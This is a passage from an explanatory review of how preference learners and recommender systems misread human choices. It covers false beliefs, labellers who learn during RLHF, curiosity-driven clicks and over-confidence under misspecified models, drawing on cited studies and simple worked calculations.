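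Elfie never walked any of the routes, so participants could not find out what the ground was really like. The researchers scored the feedback by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground. They then estimated how much of the message's effect on feedback went through participants' ratings of the risk. The figures below compare people who read that the ground was stable with people who read that it was slippery, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

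| Pictures | Change in rated risk of slipping | Change in feedback through that rating | Remaining change in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.33 | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
| Ice | −0.92 | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

People who read that the ground was stable thought slipping less likely and favoured routes closer to the holes. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. The difference between grass and ice was not significant either.

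The messages had a large total effect, about one standard deviation, but how much of it came through changes in belief is less certain. The ratings account for a little over half of the effect with grass and about a third with ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single five-point question missed, or participants doing what they thought was expected of them. To discourage this, the researchers wrote the messages as descriptions of the ground, not instructions about which route to pick. Because they randomised the messages but not the ratings, the link from rating to feedback relies partly on statistical adjustment.

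The researchers did not train a preference learner on this feedback, so the misreading is an inference, though a small one. In their slippery version of the game, participants lose 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and a square beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of slipping in. Ignoring the discount on later points, crossing one such square loses about 33 points on average, so a participant who believes the ground is slippery will walk four extra squares to avoid it. If the ground is actually stable, she loses 4 points for no benefit, and a preference learner given that fact has to attribute the detour to noise or to a dislike of edges. Since she will make the same detour on every similar map, noise explains it less and less well.

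The experiment gave people their beliefs in a message, so it doesn't show how they acquire false beliefs from experience or how long they keep them. Shaheen and colleagues suspect that some false beliefs would last, because a cautious user, like the woman who never returns to the new café, could stop a robot from ever taking the path that would prove her wrong. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can lock in this kind of mistake in bandit problems.

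### People who label data while learning the task

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labellers compare examples of a system's behaviour, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and the system learns to score well on that model. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, suggest that a labeller might not fully understand the instructions at first and might come to understand them by working through examples. Her early labels would then reflect her misunderstanding, and a reward model that treats all her labels alike would learn a mixture of what she meant early on and later.

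This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Giles and Chan give the labeller as an example, but they tested only simulated learners. There is better evidence that beliefs affect labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in each pair it drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

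Participants who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group. They used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result supports the general claim that labels depend on beliefs, but it is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect.

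Labellers also change during a session, though not always for the better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed people who sorted small photographs into ten categories. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 of them accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Some of these had failed attention checks and were probably clicking at random. The researchers were looking for declines, so their count doesn't show how many labellers improved. It does contradict the assumption that a labeller follows the same rule throughout. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the unconfirmed possibility that changes in a labeller's state systematically distort preference labels, and that the distortion carries through to the trained system. Testing whether learning has this effect would require following labellers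 from their first comparison and training separate reward models on their early and late labels.

An obvious precaution is to let people practise before their labels are collected. Giles and Chan note that this is already common, and their simulations support it, since an observer that ignored learning did worst on the earliest demonstrations. Practice won't help with labellers who tire, and it works poorly if people can avoid the experience that would correct them. The woman could practise for a month and never go back to the new café, whereas five compulsory visits would reduce her chance of abandoning it from 43% to 18%. So practice rounds should probably include cases that labellers would otherwise avoid or dismiss, and show them how those cases turn out.

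Training can also teach people to choose in the way the observer assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants a rule for comparing courses of action, such as adding up the rewards along each one. The participants' choices came to follow the rule closely. But when they had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the rules taught, and the researchers suspect that the training had tired them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the system's known limitations, or repeatedly showing them its current behaviour while they work. This addresses a different error, since a labeller who applies the observer's rule perfectly can still be wrong about whether the ground is slippery.

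### What a mistaken choice is evidence of

People's choices, even mistaken ones, may still be the best evidence of what they want. People usually know more about their own lives than an observer does, and the alternatives, such as asking them or guessing, also have problems. But a choice depends on both reward and belief, so it isn't evidence of reward alone.

Suppose a walker takes a detour around a cliff edge that the observer knows isn't slippery. She may dislike edges, or she may think this one is slippery. Say that each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, and that she makes the detour if either or both are true. The detour then has three equally likely explanations: she only dislikes edges, she only thinks this one is slippery, or both. She dislikes edges in two of the three, so the detour should raise the observer's belief that she dislikes them from 50% to 67%.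 An observer that assumes she knows the edge isn't slippery will raise it to 100%, treating the detour as much stronger evidence of her tastes than it is.

If she makes the same detour every day for a year, the correct figure is still 67%, because both explanations predict every detour equally well. The observer needs a different kind of evidence. It could ask her how likely she thinks she is to slip, as Shaheen and colleagues did, or watch her on ground she knows is firm. If she still avoids the edge there, she dislikes edges, but if she walks along it, her belief about slipping caused the detour.

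Choices alone can sometimes reveal people's preferences if the choices are varied enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make many separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where their preferences determine how they trade one type of error against another. For example, a doctor who treats at a 10% risk of disease evidently minds a missed case far more than an unnecessary treatment. Her decisions in clear-cut cases would reveal little about how she weighs the two. The paper proves that preferences can be easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can recover them exactly even from some people who don't decide optimally.

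That result is encouraging, but it applies to one-off decisions and requires data on many of them. For tasks that involve a series of actions, Reddy and colleagues compared their method with one that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together. The joint method beat random guessing but did much worse than theirs, which had the advantage of starting with data from tasks where the person's goals were already known.

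## Curiosity about a thing and liking for it

Curiosity can mislead an observer about what a person likes, even when she knows what her options are worth and has no false beliefs. Suppose a reader sees the headline "Doctors name the worst food to eat before bed". She opens the story, learns that the food is cheese, and closes it. She didn't expect to enjoy the article, the answer won't change what she eats because she never eats in the evening, and she would be happy never to see another story like it. A news app that learns from clicks will count this as choosing the story over everything else on the screen, and will probably show her more like it.

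### The wish to fill a gap

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge. According to this information-gap theory, people have to know something about a subject before they can notice a gap. A reader of the headline knows about the doctors, the bedtime and the existence of a worst food, and lacks only its name. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), whose title means "I saved you a click", defines clickbait by this deliberate omission. Loewenstein also wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it tends to disappoint.

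Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, use "curiosity" only for a desire for information that doesn't depend on its helping with decisions. Curiosity in this sense differs from the exploration in the café example, which made no sense on the woman's last visit. The reader might still open the cheese story out of curiosity on the last day of her subscription.

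Curiosity also differs from a taste for variety, which Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity*, treat as a stable trait of a person. They treat curiosity as a state that depends on the person, the item and the moment. If a reader likes variety, an app that mixes up her feed this week can reasonably do so again next week. But if she is curious about which food is worst to eat before bed, her curiosity ends when she learns the answer.

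Liking here means how much she values reading the story. She can like a story without being curious about it, as when she rereads an old favourite. She is curious about the cheese story without liking it.

### How the click misleads

The argument that the app misreads her click has four premises:

1. She opened the story to learn the fact that the headline left out.
2. People can want such a fact without liking the story or others of its kind.
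3. Once she had the fact, she had no further reason to want the story.
4. The app takes her click as evidence that she values this story, and stories like it, above the ones she passed over.

It follows that the app raises its estimate of her liking for such stories by more than the click justifies.

The app can't observe why she clicked, but its developers could find out why readers in general do. They could show half the readers the headline "Cheese is the worst food to eat before bed". If few of them opened the story, most people who clicked the original headline probably wanted only the missing word.

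The click is still some evidence that she enjoys health stories, because people who enjoy them are more likely to click. Suppose the app starts with a 50% probability that she enjoys them, and that an ordinary headline would get clicks from 60% of people who enjoy health stories and 10% of other people. A click is then evidence of 6 to 1, which raises the probability to 86%. For a headline that leaves out the fact, suppose the figures are 70% and 50%. A click is then evidence of only 1.4 to 1, and the probability should rise to 58%. After five clicks on such headlines it should be 84%, but an app that treated them as ordinary headlines would put it above 99.9%.

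Premise 3 needs the most care, because she may well click on the next such headline too. It opens a new gap in her knowledge, which she wants to close as much as the last one. The app will therefore predict her clicks correctly but still be wrong about what she likes, and its developers won't find the mistake by checking its predictions against more clicks.

### Whether curiosity is itself a preference

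An economist might reply that the app has made no mistake, because the reader preferred knowing the answer to not knowing it and gave up half a minute to get it. This objection is serious, since there is good support for the idea that people value information in itself. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea that information is rewarding through earlier psychology, and *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several experiments in which people made real sacrifices to satisfy their curiosity. In Golman and Loewenstein's theory, a person's utility depends on what she knows and what she attends to, as well as on material outcomes.

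The click does reveal a preference, as the objection says, but it was a preference for finding out, and the app treats it as a preference for the story or for health stories in general. Finding out usually satisfies her curiosity for good. Once she knows the name of the food, she won't need to learn it again. Hunger comes back, so a good lunch today is a reason to expect that she will want a similar one tomorrow. Li and Tuzhilin make the same assumption about curiosity when they define it only for items a person has not yet consumed.

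The click also doesn't show that she was better off for having seen the headline. If curiosity is a kind of deprivation, the headline caused the discomfort that the story then relieved. She may sensibly prefer clicking to wondering and still prefer a feed that never made her wonder. The app records only the first preference, because it never offers her that feed.

Some curious people do want more of the same. Someone who buys a detective novel pays to have a question raised and then answered, and she may buy another next month. WAMC's *Is Curiosity a Positive or Negative Feeling* (2017) describes a view that curiosity can be either an unsatisfied need to know or an interest that people pursue because they expect to enjoy it. An observer that took the second kind as a sign of liking for the category would often be right. Loewenstein also thought that people become more curious about the subjects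 they know most about, so frequent curiosity about birds is decent evidence of a liking for birds. It is a mistake, though, to give the same weight to a click made to satisfy a need to know.

People's feelings about knowing something can also lead an observer to underestimate how much they care about it. Golman and Loewenstein point out that people often turn down free medical tests, and attribute this to a wish not to dwell on bad possibilities. An observer might conclude that a patient who declines a test doesn't care about the result, when she declined because she cares about it a great deal.

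### What readers think after clicking

To find out how often clicks and liking diverge, researchers have to ask people whether they liked what they clicked on. Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), gave 32 people four lists of fifteen news items to browse on a mobile device. Three experts had labelled every item as high or low in quality. Just after clicking on an item, participants rated how much they expected to like it. They rated how much they had liked it just after reading it, and again once they had finished the list.

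People clicked on 209 of the 576 low-quality items they were shown (36%) and 422 of the 1,344 high-quality ones (31%). But they liked the low-quality items less, by 0.32 standard deviations before reading and 0.74 afterwards. An observer that ranked the two groups of items by click rate would therefore put them in the wrong order.

In the ratings before reading, participants already expected to like the low-quality items less when they clicked on them. This would make sense if something other than anticipated enjoyment drew them in, and Lu and colleagues suggest that more persuasive titles are part of the explanation. Curiosity is a plausible reason why such titles work, though the study doesn't isolate it. The experts counted false, vulgar and badly written stories as low quality, as well as those with incomplete headlines. The study had only 32 readers, who had to answer questions after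 every click, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary browsing.

In *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (2018), Lu, Zhang and Ma found that clicks did not match readers' preferences, and that those preferences often changed during and after reading. They built a model that predicted whether a reader liked a story she had clicked on, using its quality and context along with behaviour such as reading speed and time on the page. These predictions gave better estimates than clicks of how satisfied readers were with a whole list of stories. An observer can therefore do a good deal better than counting clicks, but training the model required readers' own ratings.

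### A curiosity score for recommendations

Li and Tuzhilin want to measure curiosity so that recommender systems can make use of it. Their score for an item that a person hasn't yet consumed is

C = f · exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

Here g is the gap between what she knows and what the item contains, and f measures, from 0 to 1, how much she has consumed that resembles the item. The average gap she has met lately is τ, with recent gaps counting more, and σ sets how quickly curiosity falls away from its peak. With f = 0.5, τ = 4 and σ = 1.2, the score peaks at 0.5 when the gap is 2 and drops to about 0.02 when the gap is 5. The score is zero if she has consumed nothing similar. Five axioms based on Loewenstein's theory give the formula its general shape, but many other formulas also satisfy them. Li and Tuzhilin add four conditions, partly for simplicity, to arrive at this one.

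They tested the score on 283 people, who each rated their curiosity about fifteen films. In line with the theory, people were most curious at an intermediate gap, and this gap was smaller for films close to what they already knew. Participants also imagined a recommendation as similar as possible to a film they had seen and loved. Their average curiosity about it was only 1.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that people can like something without being curious about it.

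The score's correlation with reported curiosity was 0.636 when Li and Tuzhilin used the gap sizes they had planned when choosing the films. The correlation was 0.598 when they calculated the gaps from data, as a platform would have to. Three rival measures, based on surprise or a taste for variety, had correlations between 0.589 and 0.611, so the main computed version was no better than its rivals overall, though representing the films another way raised its correlation to 0.621.

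The larger problem for separating curiosity from liking is that the survey did not measure how much participants expected to like each film. The score may partly measure liking. It rises with the number of similar items a person has already consumed, which an ordinary recommender system would treat as a sign that she likes them, and the computed gap comes from a model that Li and Tuzhilin trained to predict clicks. The study is also of little help with the cheese story, because they assume that curiosity depends on an item's content and not on how someone presents it. They tested this assumption with two films that differed in popularity and framing, and found average curiosity of 1.61 and 1.60. Both averages are so near the bottom of the scale that there was little curiosity for the framing to change.

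Li and Tuzhilin then ran a controlled experiment on a large Asian video platform, with 516,201 users over one month in 2021. Roughly half the users got the platform's existing recommendations. For the rest, the system added a simplified version of the curiosity score to its usual estimate of relevance.

| Outcome per recommendation | Effect of adding the curiosity score |
|---|---|
| User clicked | +2.75 percentage points |
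| User finished the video | +1.97 percentage points |
| Time watched | +0.71 minutes |

Because the experiment was large and used random assignment, the score very likely caused these increases. Users opened more videos and stayed with many of them, which counts against the idea that the system merely tricked people into opening videos they quit at once. But a viewer may finish a video just to learn a fact revealed at the end, so even finishing it is only moderate evidence that she liked it.

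The extra viewing time is harder to interpret. Videos on the platform averaged about three minutes, so 2.75 extra clicks per hundred recommendations would add less than 0.1 minutes per recommendation even if users watched those videos in full. Most of the 0.71 minutes must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from users choosing longer videos or watching more of the videos they would have opened anyway. The extra viewing adds up to about 37 minutes per user over a month. Li and Tuzhilin did not ask users whether they enjoyed that time or later regretted it, so we can't tell who benefited.

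The effect also varied widely with age. For clicks, it was 11.46 percentage points larger among users under 30 than among those who hadn't given their age, and 13.84 points smaller among users over 60. Li and Tuzhilin accept that curiosity-based recommendations can backfire for people who prefer familiar content. To learn about satisfaction, a platform would need to survey a random sample of users some time after they had watched, or let users say that they had only been curious.

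### The first play of a song

Music is useful for studying this because people play the same song many times. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, analysed about 11 million interactions by 40,600 users of the streaming service Deezer. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a listen and anything shorter as a skip. They then estimated the probability that a user would listen to a song rather than skip it, given how many times that user had already listened to it.

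This probability rose over the early plays, peaked around the tenth, and fell as listeners apparently tired of the song. The same researchers had earlier found a similar rise and fall for newly released songs. They treat the first play separately because people may play a song once out of interest, and they regard later behaviour as more representative of preference.

Part of the rise may come from changes in who was listening. People who disliked a song after two plays would often not return to it, so its fans would make up more of the later listeners. The fall is harder to explain this way, because the people still playing a song after twenty listens should be the ones who liked it most.

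A common method in recommender systems makes confidence that a user likes a song proportional to the number of plays, so the first play counts as much as the tenth. Sguerra and colleagues instead weighted each play by how likely people were to listen at that stage, given how long ago they had last heard the song. On the Deezer data, their best weighting raised the share of relevant songs that appeared in the top ten recommendations from 2.39% to 2.47%, a statistically significant but small gain. The result doesn't show how much to discount a first play, which has no previous listen to measure from and was given a default value of 0.5.

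Still, there is good reason to discount a first play, because the listener, like someone visiting the new café for the first time, may only be finding out whether she likes it. But many listeners never play a song twice, so the observer has only the first play to go on. An early skip also calls for caution, since she might have come to like the song by the tenth play.

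## Wrong estimates and over-confident estimates

An observer that gives too much weight to a first play, a trial visit or a curious click can estimate a preference wrongly, and it can be more confident in its estimate than the evidence justifies. Suppose a listener would enjoy 60% of a band's songs. After three plays, one music app puts the figure at 80%, give or take 25 points, and another puts it at 60%, give or take one point. The first app's estimate is too high, but its range includes the right answer, and more plays should bring the estimate down. The second app's estimate is right by luck, because three plays can't justify a one-point margin. If the plays had gone differently, it would have given another figure with the same narrow margin.

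A single wrong estimate may be bad luck, so bias and over-confidence show up only over many cases. An observer is biased if its estimates of many people tend to be wrong in the same direction. It is over-confident if, for example, only 70% of the claims it makes with 90% certainty turn out to be true, even if its errors balance out.

Over-confidence makes a wrong estimate harder to correct. To return to even odds, an observer that is 60% sure of a ranking needs contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, while one that is 99.9% sure needs 999 to 1.

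### How certainty grows too fast

As with the two cafés, an observer that assumes 10% random choices multiplies the odds in favour of an option by 0.95/0.05 = 19 each time the person chooses it. If the observer starts with even odds, then after a choices of one option and b choices of the other, the odds in favour of the first are

19ᵃ⁻ᵇ

This formula depends only on the counts, not on what the person knew when she chose. The observer's confidence therefore grows exponentially with one option's lead over the other, regardless of what the choices reveal about her preferences.

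Suppose a listener picks one of two playlists every morning. She has only a vague idea of which suits her, so she picks the better one on 60% of mornings, independently each time. Each choice therefore favors the chosen playlist by odds of 1.5 to 1. When one playlist has been chosen two more times than the other, the observer should assign a 69% probability to its being better, but it assigns 99.7%. When the lead is five, it should assign 88%, but it assigns odds of about 2.5 million to 1. The logarithm of its odds is always about 7.3 times too large, as if it had counted each morning about seven times.

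This observer has no tendency to favour either playlist and always ranks them as a correct observer would, but it is far too certain of its rankings. Over 20 mornings, there is a 13% chance that she picks the worse playlist more often and a 12% chance of a tie. Whenever there is no tie, one playlist leads by at least two choices, and the observer is at least 99.7% sure that it is the better one. About one in seven of these judgements is wrong, when no more than three in a thousand should be.

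Developers could fix this case by assuming the right amount of noise, because the listener's choices are independent and equally informative. The same fix failed in the café example because a learner's choices differ in how much they reveal.

A wrong model can also leave an observer too unsure. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper notices an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In simulations, they compared how spread out the robot's belief was with how spread out it would have been if the robot had known the person's real options. Robots tended to be over-confident when they overlooked some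 of the person's options and under-confident when they included options the person didn't have.

In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so she walked through lava to reach it and never considered the route that avoided the lava. The robot's belief about her rewards was very inaccurate, but less certain than a correct belief would have been. So a wrong model doesn't always produce over-confidence. It produces over-confidence when it treats choices as more informative than they are, as the noisily optimal model does when a person chooses something just to try it out.

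### The closest wrong answer

More observations don't necessarily correct a wrong estimate. If an observer's model is correct, its belief converges on the true value as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with a wrong model, under certain conditions, the belief still narrows to a particular set of possibilities. This set may contain more than one possibility, and the belief may keep shifting among them.

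*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first analysis of this kind, and explains that the set consists of the model's closest fits to the truth. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of choice x, and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x)·ln[p(x)/q(x)]

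It is zero when the hypothesis predicts the choices perfectly, and it grows as the predictions get worse. After n independent choices, the logarithm of the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 is roughly

n·[D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)]

The observer therefore becomes certain of whichever hypothesis fits better, at an exponential rate, even if both fit badly.

The hypothesis that best fits someone's behaviour can easily be false. Suppose a news reader values in-depth stories more than teasing ones, but out of curiosity she opens 60 teasing stories for every 40 in-depth ones. The observer considers two hypotheses, that she prefers teasing stories or that she prefers in-depth ones, and under each it expects her to open the preferred kind 95% of the time. Both predictions are poor, but the false hypothesis fits her choices better, with a divergence of 0.56 compared with 1.14 for the true one.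 After 100 stories, the observer will typically put the odds in favour of the false hypothesis at more than 10²⁵ to 1.

Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem to the observer, because the rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) makes the general point that when the truth lies outside the model, the observer still puts all of its belief on possibilities inside it. The hypothesis that the reader clicks out of curiosity starts with a probability of zero and stays there.

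If two hypotheses fit equally badly, the observer can become certain of either one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with an observer that thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that heads and tails differ by four or more, which makes the observer more than 99% sure of one of the wrong answers. More tosses make this worse, because the typical gap between heads and tails keeps growing. An observer watching someone choose at random between two playlists she likes equally would have the same problem if it assumed that she must prefer one.

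Biologists have met a similar problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes how a method that compares trees that are almost equally wrong can assign increasing confidence to a wrong result when the amount of data is very large.

The standard version of Berk's result assumes that every observation comes independently from the same distribution, and Chan and colleagues point out that a learner's choices don't. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, discuss a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. This still doesn't cover a learner, whose choices depend on what happened before. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) reports that Berk's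 conclusion also holds for actions that aren't independent, provided that the probabilities of those actions eventually settle down. Its theory concerns people who learn from the results of their own actions, so it doesn't apply directly to an outside observer.

For an observer comparing two playlists, though, the formula 19ᵃ⁻ᵇ is enough to show the long-run result. Once the listener settles on one playlist, the observer becomes certain that it is better, at the same rate whether or not it is.

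### Simulated learners

These arguments don't establish how much harm the wrong model does after only a few choices. Chan and colleagues tested this in their inverse bandit problem with four arms, each with a reward probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. A simulated person made five choices, and an observer formed a belief about all four probabilities from those choices alone. The observer did this once with the right model of how the person learned, and once with the epsilon-optimal model set to 10% random choices.

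They scored each of the observer's beliefs by its log-density at the true rewards, which is higher when the belief is more concentrated there. The observer started with a uniform belief, which has a density of 1 everywhere and so scores 0. A positive score therefore means that watching the person improved the observer's estimate, and a negative score means that it made the estimate worse.

| How the simulated person chose | Score with the right model | Score assuming noisy optimality |
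|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy: the arm with the best record, with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit: an optimistic estimate of each arm, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: the same arm after a payoff, another after none | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The right model did better than the noisily optimal model for all five kinds of learner. For three of them, the noisily optimal model did worse than no observation at all. Chan and colleagues mention the negative scores for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling in their text, but their table also shows a negative score for the upper credible limit, the lowest of the three.

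Much of the harm comes from the first choice, which is as uninformative here as the first visit to the new café was. After seeing it, the observer should still give the chosen arm a 25% chance of being the best, but an observer who assumes she is noisily optimal gives it 92.5%, and 99.8% if she picks the same arm again.

The results for Thompson sampling are the clearest example of over-confidence. With the right model, the observer scored only 0.02, so five choices by this kind of learner contain almost no information about her rewards. A good observer would end up about as uncertain as it began. The observer with the wrong model instead became more confident, and its estimates were worse than the ones it started with.

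Chan and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of over-confidence, but the score can't fully separate over-confidence from bias, because the density at the truth is lower both when an estimate is centred in the wrong place and when it is too narrow. The score still penalises confident errors heavily, since the logarithm falls without limit as the density approaches zero.

The exact figures are also uncertain, because Chan and colleagues approximated the beliefs by random sampling. They give a score of 1.55 for a person who really was noisily optimal, which is higher than an exact calculation would allow. Such a person's choices reveal only which arm is best, so they can raise the density at the truth by a factor of four at most, a score of 1.39 (in natural logarithms). A single random first choice, read as noisily optimal, lowers the expected score to −1.4, so an exact calculation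 would probably make the wrong model look worse. The ranking of the two models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them.

Giles and Chan let their observer watch for much longer than five choices. Their simulated person crossed a slippery grid of 5 by 5 squares with one hole and two squares that gave rewards. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 4, which made 25 possible combinations, and the observer began by giving each a probability of 4%. The person began by valuing every move at zero, chose moves by the Boltzmann formula using her current estimates, and updated those estimates after each route.

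After 181 routes, an observer that treated the learner as stationary gave the true combination an average probability barely above 4% over 150 runs. An observer that made the reverse mistake, treating a stationary person as a learner, also ended up barely above 4%, so assuming that everyone is learning isn't a safe default either.

An observer could average 4% by learning nothing and still giving every combination about 4%, or by being certain of one combination in every run and right in one run out of 25. The average doesn't show which is closer to what happened, but the second seems more likely, because an observer that multiplies together the evidence from 181 routes will rarely stay undecided.

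The observer did much better when it knew that the person was learning, even if it was wrong about the details, than when it treated her as stationary. Giles and Chan varied a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a learner judges a move by the rewards that followed it rather than by her earlier estimate of them. When the learner had λ = 0.5, the observer gave the truth a probability of at least 20% for every value of λ it assumed from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest mismatches led to results about as bad as treating the learner as stationary.

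This is encouraging, since nobody knows exactly how real people learn. But the wrong models in this comparison belonged to the same family as the right one, and the person's noise level was always known. Both experiments used simulated people. Giles and Chan explain that with a real person they would not have known the true rewards or how she learned, and so could not have checked the observer's answer.

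### How small an error in the model can do damage

Researchers have also studied wrong models of people more generally, mostly for people whose biases don't change. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or expected good outcomes too often, among other biases. An observer tried to identify each person's rewards from 64 equally likely possibilities. When it assumed Boltzmann choice, it did worse than if it had kept its initial belief.

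Their example of a short-sighted person shows why. She can reach a small reward nearby or a large one further away, but she plans only four steps ahead, so she overlooks the large one and heads for the small one. A Boltzmann observer assumes that she considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

As in Giles and Chan's experiment, a roughly correct model was often good enough. An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. However, none of the simulated people learned during the experiment. Someone who is always short-sighted makes the same kind of mistake on her hundredth route as on her first, so the observer can use a single correction. If she were learning, the observer would need a correction that changed with her experience.

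Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour guarantees a nearly correct estimate of their rewards. Their observer reports only the rewards that best explain the choices, with no measure of certainty, so their results are about wrong estimates rather than over-confident ones. They first proved that there is no such guarantee in general. For any problem with a continuous range of actions, any set of recorded choices and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but whose rewards the observer estimates with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

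The proof works by designing a person to fit the data. Suppose the observer has recorded a pilot firing a thruster at 41.37% power. The designed pilot behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that she has an odd tendency to use exactly 41.37%. This barely changes her overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the observer should infer about her rewards from the recorded action. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely in practice, which seems right.

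They also proved a more hopeful result. If θ stands for the numbers that describe the true rewards, and θ̃ for the observer's estimate of them, then under one further assumption

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

D is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, in the situations she encounters. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error in the rewards. The number c measures how sharply the probability of her choices falls as the assumed rewards move away from the ones that best explain those choices. The further assumption, called strong log-concavity, is that c is greater than zero. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla.

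Hong and colleagues apply the bound to people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how the world works. For false beliefs, D is at most 2·A·R/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the person's beliefs, where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800. A total error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities then allows a divergence of up to 8, well above the 1.14 for the hopeless prediction about the news reader. So the bound shows that better models help, but it may be too loose to show that a particular model is good enough.

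The assumption also fails for a learner's first choices. Someone who has tried nothing and has no other information chooses the same way whatever her true rewards are. The probability of her choice doesn't fall as the assumed rewards change, so no c greater than zero satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the choices most likely to mislead the observer.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were "still learning" to play Lunar Lander by stopping a computer pilot's training early. The observer had to infer where each pilot was trying to land. Its error rose less than proportionally as the pilots' behaviour diverged from the assumed model. But each pilot stayed at one level of skill while the observer watched, so this was another test of fixed biases. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single computer pilot to imitate all of them.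 The observer's estimates improved as the assumed model came closer to this imitation. This is useful evidence from real human behaviour, but combining all the recordings into one fixed pilot removed any improvement the players made as they practised.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change her preferences but can create a large distance, and two sets of tiny rewards can be very close while ranking everything in opposite order. They instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two sets of rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an obscure condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly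 unexamined.

Using this distance, they proved that the Boltzmann model can't guarantee a good estimate if the person's behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how much she discounts the future, or about how likely her actions are to have various results. With either of these last two errors, however small, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, and at that distance the estimated rewards may be almost unrelated to the true ones.

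This fragility arises partly because someone who is nearly indifferent between two options chooses almost the same way whichever one she prefers. With β = 1, someone who values one desk layout 0.02 more than another chooses it on 50.5% of days. If her preference were reversed, she would choose it on 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in modelling her behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

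She would hardly mind that mistake, since she barely cares which layout she gets. But Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it counts the mistake as a complete reversal. Their theorems also concern the worst case, so they show that a good estimate isn't guaranteed, but not how bad a typical estimate is. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some possible rewards in advance might avoid part of the problem, as long as the true rewards aren't ruled out too.

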